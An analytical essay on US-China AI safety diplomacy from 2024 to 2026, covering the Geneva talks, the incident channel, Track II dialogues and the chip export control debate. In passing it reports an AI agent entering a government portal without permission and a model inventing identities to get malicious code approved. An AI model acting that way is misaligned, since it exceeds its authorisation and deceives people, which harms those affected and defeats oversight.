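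Leeds and Savun also found that the risk of an alliance ending early rose by 88 per cent if either ally's share of world power had changed by more than a tenth since signing. China's rise has shifted its balance of power with the United States by much more than that since the two signed their maritime agreement in 1998. Alliances that required a lot of peacetime military coordination were also more likely to end in a violation. Leeds and Savun had expected the opposite and had no clear explanation, but suspected that allies quickly fell out over the coordination itself. Regular contact may help a safety arrangement, but an elaborate joint organisation gives the parties more to quarrel about.

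### Which agreements survive?

Lippert (2025), in *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe*, compared 22 European agreements limiting non-nuclear forces since the First World War. He judged 13 of them successful, four unsuccessful and five partly successful. None of the four conditions he examined was necessary for success, and rivalry between great powers appeared about as often on the path to success as on the path to failure.

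What the rivals agreed to limit mattered more. Agreements to keep a particular place demilitarised, such as Svalbard or Finland's Åland Islands, did well. Agreements that capped rival great powers' whole arsenals, with no outside body to run them, did badly, and the London and Anglo-German naval treaties of the 1930s scored zero. Here too the easier promises lasted longer, as Downs and colleagues would expect. Lippert also found that the agreements on Kosovo, Georgia and Ukraine's Donbas region matched on all his conditions but did not all end the same way, so conditions of this kind can't predict every outcome.

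Legal form is less consistently linked to how long agreements last. Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* found that agreements the United States makes as treaties, with the Senate's consent, outlast those a president makes alone. He thinks this is because winning that consent takes political effort, which signals a stronger commitment. In the alliance data, though, states broke formal treaties about as often as less formal agreements. The cases in the table show no advantage for treaties either, since the 1972 naval agreement, which never went to the Senate, has outlived New START, which did.

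Countries that leave international bodies often return, as China did to most of the channels it cut in 2022. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) count 488 exits since 1914 and describe them as often strategic, costly and temporary. In an earlier study (2024), they found that exits do not usually end an organisation, although losing a founding member can hasten its end.

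There is much less evidence on sanctions. According to CEPR's *The Human Consequences of Economic Sanctions*, the share of countries under American, European or UN sanctions rose from less than 4 per cent in the early 1960s to 27 per cent. Researchers have mostly studied whether sanctions make the target give way, and less often how they affect other agreements between the same states. Mertens, who studies how sanctioned states retaliate, finds that international organisations can reduce the risk of escalation, even for major powers facing equally strong opponents. This finding is encouraging for the dispute itself, but it doesn't show that cooperation on unrelated issues is safe.

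The closest measure of spillover comes from treaty withdrawals. In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt examined 2,579 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2010 and found 572 cases in which a state left while others stayed. He compared members of each abandoned treaty with non-members, before and after the first exit. Over the next seven years, members ratified 7.9 per cent fewer agreements with the state that had left, while non-members did not react in the same way. The damage spread to other subjects only when the abandoned treaty concerned security or economics. The drop is modest, but Schmidt counted only formal exits, and cooperation between Washington and Beijing has usually stopped through cancelled meetings and unanswered phone calls.

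## What have the United States and China agreed on AI so far?

The first official AI talks between the United States and China lapsed without either side calling them off. Delegations met in Geneva in May 2024 and both governments expected a second round, but none had taken place by the time Joe Biden left office in January 2025. Scott Bessent and He Lifeng began new talks in New York in September 2026, run by different parts of each government than the Geneva talks were.

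### Geneva, May 2024

In November 2023, the United States and China joined 26 other countries and the European Union in the Bletchley Declaration, which accepted that the most capable AI models could do serious, even catastrophic, harm. Two weeks later, Biden and Xi met in California and agreed to hold talks on AI. In 2024, each country co-sponsored the other's non-binding AI resolution at the UN General Assembly. The American resolution, in March, was about making AI safe and trustworthy, and the Chinese one, in July, was about helping poorer countries build up their own AI.

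American and Chinese delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the Americans. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America, led a group that also included officials from the science ministry, the economic planning agency and the internet regulator. Before the meeting, American officials told reporters that Washington's technology restrictions were not up for negotiation.

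The two sides issued separate accounts of the meeting. Adrienne Watson, the National Security Council's spokeswoman, called the discussion candid and constructive, and said that the Americans had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry also called the talks constructive, and said that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. Beijing also used the meeting to object sternly to American restrictions on China's AI industry, the one subject that Washington had ruled out. On the same day, the White House announced higher tariffs on Chinese electric cars, semiconductors and other goods.

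When Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, visited Beijing in August 2024, China's foreign ministry said the two sides would hold a second round of AI talks at an appropriate time. Neither government has explained why that round did not take place. The American election that November probably gave Beijing a reason to wait.

### One sentence on nuclear weapons

Both governments reported that Biden and Xi, meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is still the closest the two countries have come to a shared rule on AI.

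The Lima statement required no new commitment from Washington, because the Pentagon had already made a similar one in its 2022 review of nuclear policy. It was a bigger shift for Beijing, which two months earlier had declined to endorse a non-binding document on military AI that about 60 countries backed in Seoul. But the statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Either side could still use AI to interpret radar warnings or recommend targets, and a president with a few minutes to decide might depend heavily on both. Neither side could check whether the other was complying.

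The promise meets the two conditions that all the lasting arrangements shared, since neither government wants a machine to start a nuclear war and making the promise reveals no secrets. It also requires little of either side, and Downs and his colleagues had the same reservation about the treaties that states keep.

The 2026 summits have not clearly renewed the Lima sentence. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) does not list it among the Washington results. In Shenzhen, Xi asked that AI "always remains under human control", which is broader than the Lima sentence but includes no specific commitment.

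### From Beijing to New York

AI returned to the agenda slowly under Trump. After he met Xi in South Korea in October 2025, the Chinese government named AI as one of several fields where cooperation looked promising. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, the two leaders agreed to launch a new round of AI safety talks (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Fudan University (2026) credited the summit with bringing AI "into a more pragmatic framework" for strategic dialogue between the two countries.

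The former American officials whom Chow quotes supported the talks because they would show Washington how far China's AI had advanced and where it was vulnerable. That may well be the best argument for the talks in Washington, but it gives Beijing a reason to say as little as possible, since a government would fear exactly this kind of exposure.

Pressure grew in September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, publicly resigned and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX then called for stricter rules. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that such rules would require cooperation with China, though he also wanted to prevent China from dominating AI. Both governments were suspicious at first. Trump called the fears a "sick conspiracy" to help China, and Chinese state-backed media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering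 to help America, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The headline of PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026), published a week before the Washington summit, added that each country sees the other as the problem.

Bessent and He met on Sunday 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's Manhattan headquarters, with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer. The tariff truce, rare-earth magnets and other critical minerals topped their agenda, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. The American side kept chip export controls out of the AI talks, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert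 system to China* (2026). Washington had set the same limit in 2024, but this time it also brought a specific proposal.

Four days later, China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). It was the first within the trade talks, but the headline's "first dialogue on AI" overlooks the earlier one in Geneva.

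### The Washington texts

The early reports alone would suggest that the Washington summit produced nothing on AI. On the morning of 24 September, Trump said that AI would be a big topic with Xi, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Some commentators treated this remark as the summit's result, though the summit had hardly begun. At the White House that day, Xi called for safeguards while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026).

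The United States and China have agreed on a dialogue and a channel for incidents, according to texts published by both governments. The White House released its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit late on Friday 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own text the next day. Earlier reports that there was no agreement are out of date.

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
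|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed "on the establishment" of it |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

Trump was right about guardrails in the narrow sense that neither text restricts what a company or a government may build, but it was a mistake to infer that the two countries had no agreement at all.

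"Super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI. Most people in the field use "superintelligence" more narrowly, for a system that far outperforms humans at almost everything, and an AI incident could be serious without such a system. If Trump's meaning applies, the two channels are the same. But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also announced that both sides had agreed to use the new term, and the Chinese text keeps the old one. The Chinese foreign ministry also used the old term two days later, as did Xinhua after the Shenzhen meeting. Either Beijing never agreed to the change or it does not apply the agreement to its own documents, so the two governments' texts differ even on a minor point that should have been easy to settle.

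A larger gap is that the American text does not define an incident, as Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Berkowitz adds that nobody has explained what each side would have to tell the other. In June an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal without permission, and in August it emerged that an Anthropic model had invented identities and contacted real people to get malicious code approved. Either might be the kind of incident the two governments had in mind, or only a matter for the company involved.

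Some have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The 1963 memorandum that set up the Washington-Moscow hotline called for a teletype link rather than a telephone, and its annex specified the cable's route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki and the equipment at each end. By contrast, the 2026 texts each contain one sentence about the AI channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* noted on 17 November that public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

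So far, then, the channel is only a contact line. It could later carry a duty to notify, but neither text contains one.

### Why do trade negotiators run it?

The White House's security staff and the Chinese foreign ministry ran the AI talks in 2024, but the US Treasury and China's economic leadership run them in 2026. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, still speaks for Beijing on AI, but the commerce ministry announced the September dialogue and said it would follow up through the trade mechanism. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) also treats AI as one item in the economic talks.

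The simplest explanation for putting the AI dialogue inside the trade talks is convenience. Bessent and He were already meeting, they had reached agreements before, and each has influence with his president. A better reason may be that the dialogue might survive a dispute there that would end one run by diplomats or military officers, since China did not cut trade contacts when it cut others over Taiwan in 2022.

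The incident channel is much less protected against a trade dispute. The Treasury enforces the American rules that restrict investment in Chinese AI companies, and China's commerce ministry licenses exports of rare earths. The offices that would run the channel therefore also administer some of the trade restrictions, which would make it easy to use the channel as leverage. The Soviet and American naval officers who kept meeting during the grain embargo had no such control over trade.

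It is unclear whether trade officials are the right people to receive an urgent alert about a runaway model. The public texts would allow them to hand this work to technical staff. The longer they keep it, the more likely an alert is to look like a move in the tariff talks.

### Whose rules?

Trump objects above all to rules made by international bodies. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, welcomed the September dialogue but warned that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and Washington has asked the G20 group of the largest economies not to govern AI (Stan). In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) gathering that the United States opposed "globalist regulation" of AI, but accepted that AI's harmful side needed careful management.

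Beijing wants nearly the opposite. In July 2025 it proposed a new world organisation for AI cooperation, and it regards the UN as the main channel. When a reporter asked on 28 September whether the dialogue with Washington was enough to govern AI worldwide, Guo repeated that preference and said China was also willing to talk to the United States (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)).

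A two-country dialogue suits both governments for now, because it doesn't require Washington to accept a global regulator or Beijing to stop arguing for one. Their disagreement would matter if the dialogue produced a standard. China would probably want to take it to the UN, and the Trump administration would probably see that as the drift Kratsios warned about.

### Shenzhen, and the missing exchange

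In New York on 10 November, Bessent raised expectations for the Shenzhen meeting by saying it would advance the dialogue, whose purpose was partly to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). He expected the two sides to compare testing methods and ways of keeping human judgment in charge of the technology.

Six days later Washington announced new limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Excluding chips from the AI dialogue evidently did not oblige Washington to hold off on new chip limits while the dialogue was getting started.

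The meeting lasted about an hour. Trump's account of it is more ambitious than the Chinese embassy's. He told NBC that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence and thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails", but had not gone into what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He told Fox News that both leaders backed safety regulation and would work on reasonable rules. News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026) compares his account with the one from the Chinese embassy in Washington, which contains no specific new rules.

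Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to strengthen communication and coordination against the safety risks of AI, but it mentions no agreement on even minimum guardrails. It seems safest to treat the guardrails as Trump's description of a friendly conversation. Still, in eight weeks he had moved from wanting to leave AI exactly where it was to talking about reasonable rules, and he said he would not veto reasonable safeguards passed by Congress.

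In Xinhua's account, Xi turned next to Taiwan, telling the American side to "do the right thing" and avoid major disruptions to relations. Beijing has repeatedly suspended other contacts over Taiwan, and it could do the same with those on AI.

It is not clear whether the promised November exchange took place. Xinhua's account of Shenzhen does not mention a session. On 24 November, five days after the leaders met, Caixin published Gilad Abiri's article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the China-US AI dialogue discuss next?") with a caption that still described the next dialogue as set for November. The dialogue had apparently not met again since New York, with six days of the month left. Officials might conceivably count the leaders' own conversation as the exchange, though the caption suggests that Caixin's editors did not.

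A delay of a few weeks would matter little, but the fixed date was the main improvement on 2024, when the two sides promised a second round only at some suitable time. If officials let the date pass without setting another, the new dialogue will have no firmer commitment to meet than the old one had. Ng reports that Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, which gives them an easy opportunity to set a new date, though other issues may take up the meeting. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new chip limits, an unfinished tariff deal and changed politics in Washington as tests for the relationship, and China Briefing's *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (2026) notes that the Shenzhen talks changed no tariffs.

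### What was November supposed to settle?

The fullest public account of Chinese plans comes from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, which often explains Beijing's positions less formally than ministries do. Someone involved in the Chinese negotiations told the account that time had been very short in September, and that the two countries meant to take up concrete problems in November. The post, Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will China and the US discuss in November's AI dialogue?"), lists three:

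- **Definitions.** The two sides would work out which situations count as a major risk, and which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control.
- **Notification.** They would settle which incidents a government must report, how quickly and with what information, and what follows if it fails to report.
- **Participation.** They would place AI governance in a wider setting, in which China takes a full part and more countries have a voice.

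The second item goes well beyond a telephone number, because a duty to report with a deadline and a consequence would be a fairly strict form of incident notice. A Chinese outlet close to the government asked for this in public, which is notable given Beijing's record on reporting outbreaks. The request may have been easier to make because most of the leading models, and so perhaps most of the early incidents, are American. Kratsios's objection would apply directly to the third item.

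Abiri thinks the next subject worth discussing is what developers must do before they release a system. A shared minimum standard would go further than Bessent's similar plan to compare testing methods, which leaves each government free to require nothing.

### Talking without the governments

American and Chinese scholars, former officials and company scientists have been discussing AI for longer than their governments have. Diplomats call such unofficial meetings Track II dialogues. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University in Beijing began one on AI and national security in 2019. A year later John Allen, a retired American general who then led Brookings, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, co-wrote an essay on limiting the dangers of military AI. Participants have also worked on a shared glossary of AI terms, and comparing the two texts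 from September shows why one is useful.

The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023, with the White House's knowledge. Those meetings took place before Biden and Xi had agreed to official talks on AI.

The most specific proposals came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading scientists such as Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on red lines for AI systems. A system should not copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people make weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks by itself. It also should not mislead its makers about whether it could do any of these things. In Venice that September, they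 proposed that governments prepare together for AI emergencies.

The red lines are a ready answer to Yuyuan Tantian's question about which behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. The Venice proposal came two years before Washington and Beijing agreed on an incident channel, but this does not prove that one led to the other. The officials who drafted the September texts have not described where their ideas came from, and the danger was obvious enough that several people could have thought of a hotline independently. Track II probably helps most by letting each side find out at little risk what the other would refuse, because an official can disown a professor's suggestion but not his own.

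Chinese participants in such meetings mostly work for state institutions and seldom depart far from official positions, while the Americans speak freely but may have no influence on the administration in office. The two groups also tend to agree about the risks, which makes it easy to overestimate how close the governments are.

Since the September agreement, the unofficial dialogues have turned to practical details. In October, Brookings held a discussion on the next steps for the official talks (China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026)). Yuyuan Tantian consulted leading Track II participants and found them more optimistic about cooperation than a few months earlier. It also spoke to Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who suggested that if Washington moved slowly, his state could go first and build trust with China on a smaller scale. Several of the largest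 American AI companies have their headquarters in California, so the state can impose safeguards on them and exchange information with Chinese regulators. But the US Constitution leaves foreign agreements to the federal government, so California could not commit Washington to respond to Beijing.

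## Should chip export controls be kept out of AI safety talks or bargained over in them?

Chip export controls differ from grain embargoes and tariffs because they restrict compute, which many proposed AI safety limits would also count or cap. The American grain embargo did not change how close a Soviet destroyer could sail to an American carrier, and tariffs do not affect satellites' orbits.

Compute is convenient to limit for safety because training a leading model takes an enormous amount of it, in large buildings full of chips that come from a few factories. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, for example, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The Continuations blog post *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* suggests that Washington and Beijing agree on how many gigawatts of new data centres each may build, since AI that improves itself would need a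 great deal of new capacity.

American export rules also measure computing power. The newest one sets its threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is roughly a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. About 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips would reach it. At full speed, they would need more than four years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the level at which California's safety rules begin. So Washington already restricts Chinese companies' compute far below that level.

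Suppose American companies have 100 units of compute and Chinese companies have 10. If both countries freeze construction, the ratio stays at ten to one, and Beijing would see the freeze as another form of export control. If they agree on an equal cap of 50, American companies lose half their compute and Chinese companies may grow fivefold, but only if they can get the chips. Washington would see that cap as giving up its lead. The negotiators therefore can't settle a cap on compute without deciding what happens to the chip controls, though they can set up an incident channel without changing those controls.

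### Four years of chip controls

The Biden administration imposed the first controls in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, as a speaker recalls in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*. The controls required a licence to sell China the most advanced AI chips or the equipment for making them. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critique of the controls in the Cairo Review, traces them to a debate in 2021 and 2022 that began with how to prevent anyone from misusing advanced AI and then narrowed to China. If that history is right, Chinese officials have some reason to connect American talk of AI safety with attempts to slow China down.

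Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips for the Chinese market, and in October 2023 the US government restricted those too. In January 2025, at the end of Biden's term, his administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and for the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some models. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

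Trump has both tightened and loosened controls on chip sales to China. His administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had made for China, in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. Security experts and former officials from his first term wrote to the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, that resuming sales was "a strategic misstep", according to Phenomenal World (2025). In December Trump said he would also license the H200, which is several times as powerful. Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, said "This decision is nuts," as quoted in Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right*.

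The rule of 19 November 2026 tightened the controls again. Chinese companies that could not import chips had been able to rent time on them abroad. Now exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre providing more than the threshold amount of compute to companies with their headquarters or parent company in China. Data centres already doing this have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on, with an exception for American companies. These details come from Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

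BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Scott Bessent runs the Treasury and also leads the American side of the AI dialogue, so keeping chips off the agenda in September did not put the two subjects under different officials.

### Learning from a rival's answers

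Distillation lets a company train a model with less compute. The company sends another developer's advanced model a very large number of questions, records the answers and preferably the reasoning behind them, and trains its own model on these records. The answers contain some of what the other developer used its compute to discover.

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and describes billions of tokens (pieces of text) drawn from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. American companies block Chinese customers, so the Chinese companies allegedly went through "transfer stations", which resell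 access and hide who is using it. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that China called the accusation "groundless". The American account is detailed, but part of it can't be right as written. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after DeepSeek had released V3 and R1. Perhaps the agencies meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The error doesn't clear the companies, but it makes the accusation easier for Beijing to dismiss.

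Anthropic, one of the companies the agencies describe as victims, had already urged tighter export controls in July, arguing that distillation was helping Chinese rivals close the gap, according to Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, replies that this is a commercial complaint, not a matter of national security. It is probably both. A company that copies a model's hacking skill gains a dangerous ability, whatever its motive, but much of what the agencies list is ordinary commercial skill, such as customer service and legal writing.

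The accusation also makes it harder to exchange safety information. The agencies advised American companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, and to share intelligence with one another, the government and allies. That month, according to a Nikkei report that Stanciuc cites, American negotiators planned to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. A Chinese laboratory that agreed would be helping companies whose government had just advised them to alter the answers they give it if they suspect it of distillation.

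### Keep the controls out, so that talks can start

The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, wanted the September talks to focus on the risk that people lose control of advanced AI. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), it warned both sides against spending all their time on American complaints about distillation and Chinese complaints about export controls. It argued that the talks needed only mutual self-interest, not mutual trust. Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at Tsinghua University, took a similar view, telling Lim and Kok that the proposed alerts acknowledge "the existence of shared vulnerabilities" without requiring strategic trust first.

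Chinese state media also asked for a separation. Before the talks, the state broadcaster, CCTV, published a post that observers widely read as Beijing's conditions. It called for the two sides to distinguish a "genuine security threat" from what is "merely technological competition", and for Washington to first prove that its rules bind its own companies. The Center for American Progress thinks Washington has mostly met the second condition, since it kept Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks while leaving downloadable Chinese models alone.

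The best evidence for this position is that Washington has tightened the controls several times without ending talks on other subjects.

| American step | What followed |
|---|---|
| First chip controls, October 2022 | Biden and Xi met in Bali in November and reopened climate talks |
| Limits on weaker chips, October 2023 | In November they agreed to hold AI talks |
| Limits on memory chips and 140 more companies, December 2024 | China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States the next day |
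| Controls on affiliates of listed companies, September 2025 | China widened its mineral controls, and the two sides then suspended both measures |
| Rule on overseas data centres, November 2026 | Trump and Xi met the day it took effect, but officials had not announced an AI session by 24 November |

Beijing usually responded to new chip controls by restricting mineral exports. It did not break off safety talks over them, though it did over Taiwan. This pattern may somewhat understate the risk that controls pose to talks, because U.S. presidents can time new rules for when they think relations can withstand them.

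The 2024 Geneva meeting had no follow-up, even though chip export controls were off the agenda. Leaving the controls out makes it easier to start talks and has almost no downside for the lightest safety agreements, but it can't work for an agreement to limit compute.

### Trade some relief for safety commitments

Beijing has long wanted to negotiate over the controls. Stanciuc describes chips and chipmaking equipment as what it has "most consistently wanted reopened", but Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the September talks excluded both.

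American practice is better evidence than American statements that chip controls can be traded, because the United States has already relaxed one in return for something at least once. When it let Nvidia sell the H20 again in July 2025, Lutnick said this was part of a deal over rare-earth magnets, and Bessent said he had used the controls on the chip to negotiate. The two countries made a similar trade in late 2025, when the United States suspended its rule on affiliates and China suspended its new mineral controls.

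No safety commitment has come out of this kind of trade, though. The H200 decision was the obvious chance to ask for one, since those chips matter far more for training advanced models than the H20 does. Washington asked for a quarter of the revenue instead, so it is hard to say whether Beijing would have refused a safety condition.

Relief from chip controls may also be worth less to Beijing than Americans assume. After Washington allowed H20 sales to China, Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws and discouraged companies from buying the chip. Early in 2026 China reportedly allowed ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy H200s, according to Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*. The need for permission shows that Beijing was rationing these imports itself, probably to protect a market for Chinese chipmakers. A government that limits its own companies'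 chip purchases won't make very large concessions to have US controls eased.

The more serious objection is that export controls stop working once they can be traded away. According to an article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, even the possibility of such a trade weakens allies' reasons to cooperate and encourages companies to keep up their Chinese business while they wait for the rules to ease. The Netherlands and Japan restrict sales of chipmaking equipment at a cost to their own manufacturers. They would have little reason to continue if Washington might let China buy the same capability in exchange for soybean purchases.

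I think this objection is right about equipment and weaker about chips. Equipment lets China make its own chips indefinitely, so selling it ends the denial of chips. Selling a fixed number of chips narrows the gap by a known amount. But chips keep working for years after delivery, and Beijing could break a safety promise the next day, so Washington would have given up its leverage at the start.

Rented compute doesn't have that defect, because an overseas data centre can cut off a customer. The November rule also makes the data centre operator's supply of chips depend on an American licence. If BIS granted these licences for a few months at a time, Washington could renew them while Beijing kept its side of a bargain and let them lapse if it did not. In the repeated game, a state that cheated would then have something to lose in every later round. Beijing would have good reason to dislike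 the arrangement, because its companies would be training their models on machines that a rival could switch off and possibly monitor.

### Keep the controls, because a lead buys time

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, offers the most developed case for keeping the controls. In September 2026 he argued that AI companies should slow how fast they improve their models so that safety work can catch up. He calls this "pacing", which does not mean halting training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) estimates that even an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

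Amodei's case for export controls follows from his limit on the slowdown. Shultz quotes him saying that the slowdown should be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over those in authoritarian states. If they slow down by more than that, he expects Chinese projects to overtake them, take the risks that the Americans were avoiding and give Beijing military dominance. A longer lead therefore allows a longer slowdown, and he wants to protect the lead by barring sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and by cracking down on distillation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, praises the new incident hotline and repeats that Washington should coordinate with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

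Anthropic competes with the companies that the controls hold back, which is a reason to check the argument but not to dismiss it. Other advocates of the argument include Tarun Chhabra, who led the American delegation in Geneva in 2024. Chhabra (2025), by then speaking for Anthropic, told a Senate committee that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up.

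There is decent evidence that the controls hurt China. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes Chinese labs' shortage of compute to export controls and limited capital, and estimates that their best models are several months or more behind. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports that an analysis Anthropic cited in May 2026 estimated the total compute of Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

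If Chinese chipmakers are so far behind, one would expect Chinese models to be more than some months behind. Anthropic attributes the smaller gap to smuggling, foreign data centres and distillation. Alternatively, Chinese engineers may do more with less compute, in which case compute matters less than Amodei supposes. If Chinese models fall further behind after the November rule closes off the foreign data centres, Anthropic's explanation will look much more plausible.

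Even if he is right about compute, a lead of several months allows a slowdown of only several months, and he wants a year or two. The rest has to come from a larger lead or from China slowing down as well, which is why his plan also includes coordination with Beijing. His argument for keeping the controls therefore depends on an agreement that the controls may obstruct.

A larger American lead could lead China to act sooner, for example against Taiwan, if it feared losing its chance, as Bauschard (2026) points out in *The Race to What?*. A lead also makes AI safer only if companies use the extra time for safety work. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) observes that Silicon Valley blames China for its haste, although the fiercest pressure seems to come from other American companies. Amodei accepts that voluntary restraint isn't enough and wants a law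 limiting the pace of development. Without such a law, export controls slow China but do little to make anyone more careful.

Bessent summarized the dilemma on 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Twelve days later, he proposed incident alerts to the Chinese in Manhattan.

### Lift the controls, because they poison the talks

Chinese officials describe the controls as an attempt to stop their country from developing. Xi told Biden in a call in April 2024 that if Washington insisted on containing China's high-tech development, China was "not going to sit back and watch". Beijing also makes its objection to the controls part of its position on AI safety. In October 2023, the day after Washington restricted the weaker chips, it published its Global AI Governance Initiative. This statement of principles supports safety testing and human control, and opposes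 "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain.

George Chen, of the consultancy The Asia Group, told Lim and Kok that China sees Washington's "zero sum" mindset as the main problem. American supporters of the talks sometimes confirm that suspicion. Chow quotes Jeannette Chu, a former official who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing, as arguing that without talks Washington would be less able to exploit China's vulnerabilities.

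Critics outside China also object to how the controls divide countries. Amodei wants democracies to share chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that a catastrophic loss of control of AI would affect members and non-members alike.

The diagnosis is persuasive, but the record gives limited support to the remedy. China signed the Bletchley Declaration two weeks after the October 2023 controls, made the Lima promise about nuclear weapons while those controls were all in force, and agreed to the 2026 dialogue with chips excluded. Suspicion has not kept it from accepting light commitments. No official has yet proposed a heavy one, such as a cap on training compute, and suspicion would probably matter much more for a commitment like that.

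The easing of export controls in 2025 and 2026 is a rough test of whether relief builds goodwill. Washington released the H20 and then the H200, and in May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to new AI talks. Goodwill from the easing could explain that agreement, but the tariff truce of the same months explains it just as well. If Washington lifted all the controls, it would give up a measurable lead for goodwill it could not measure, and it would have nothing left to offer when the talks reached compute.

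### Could Washington keep a promise of relief?

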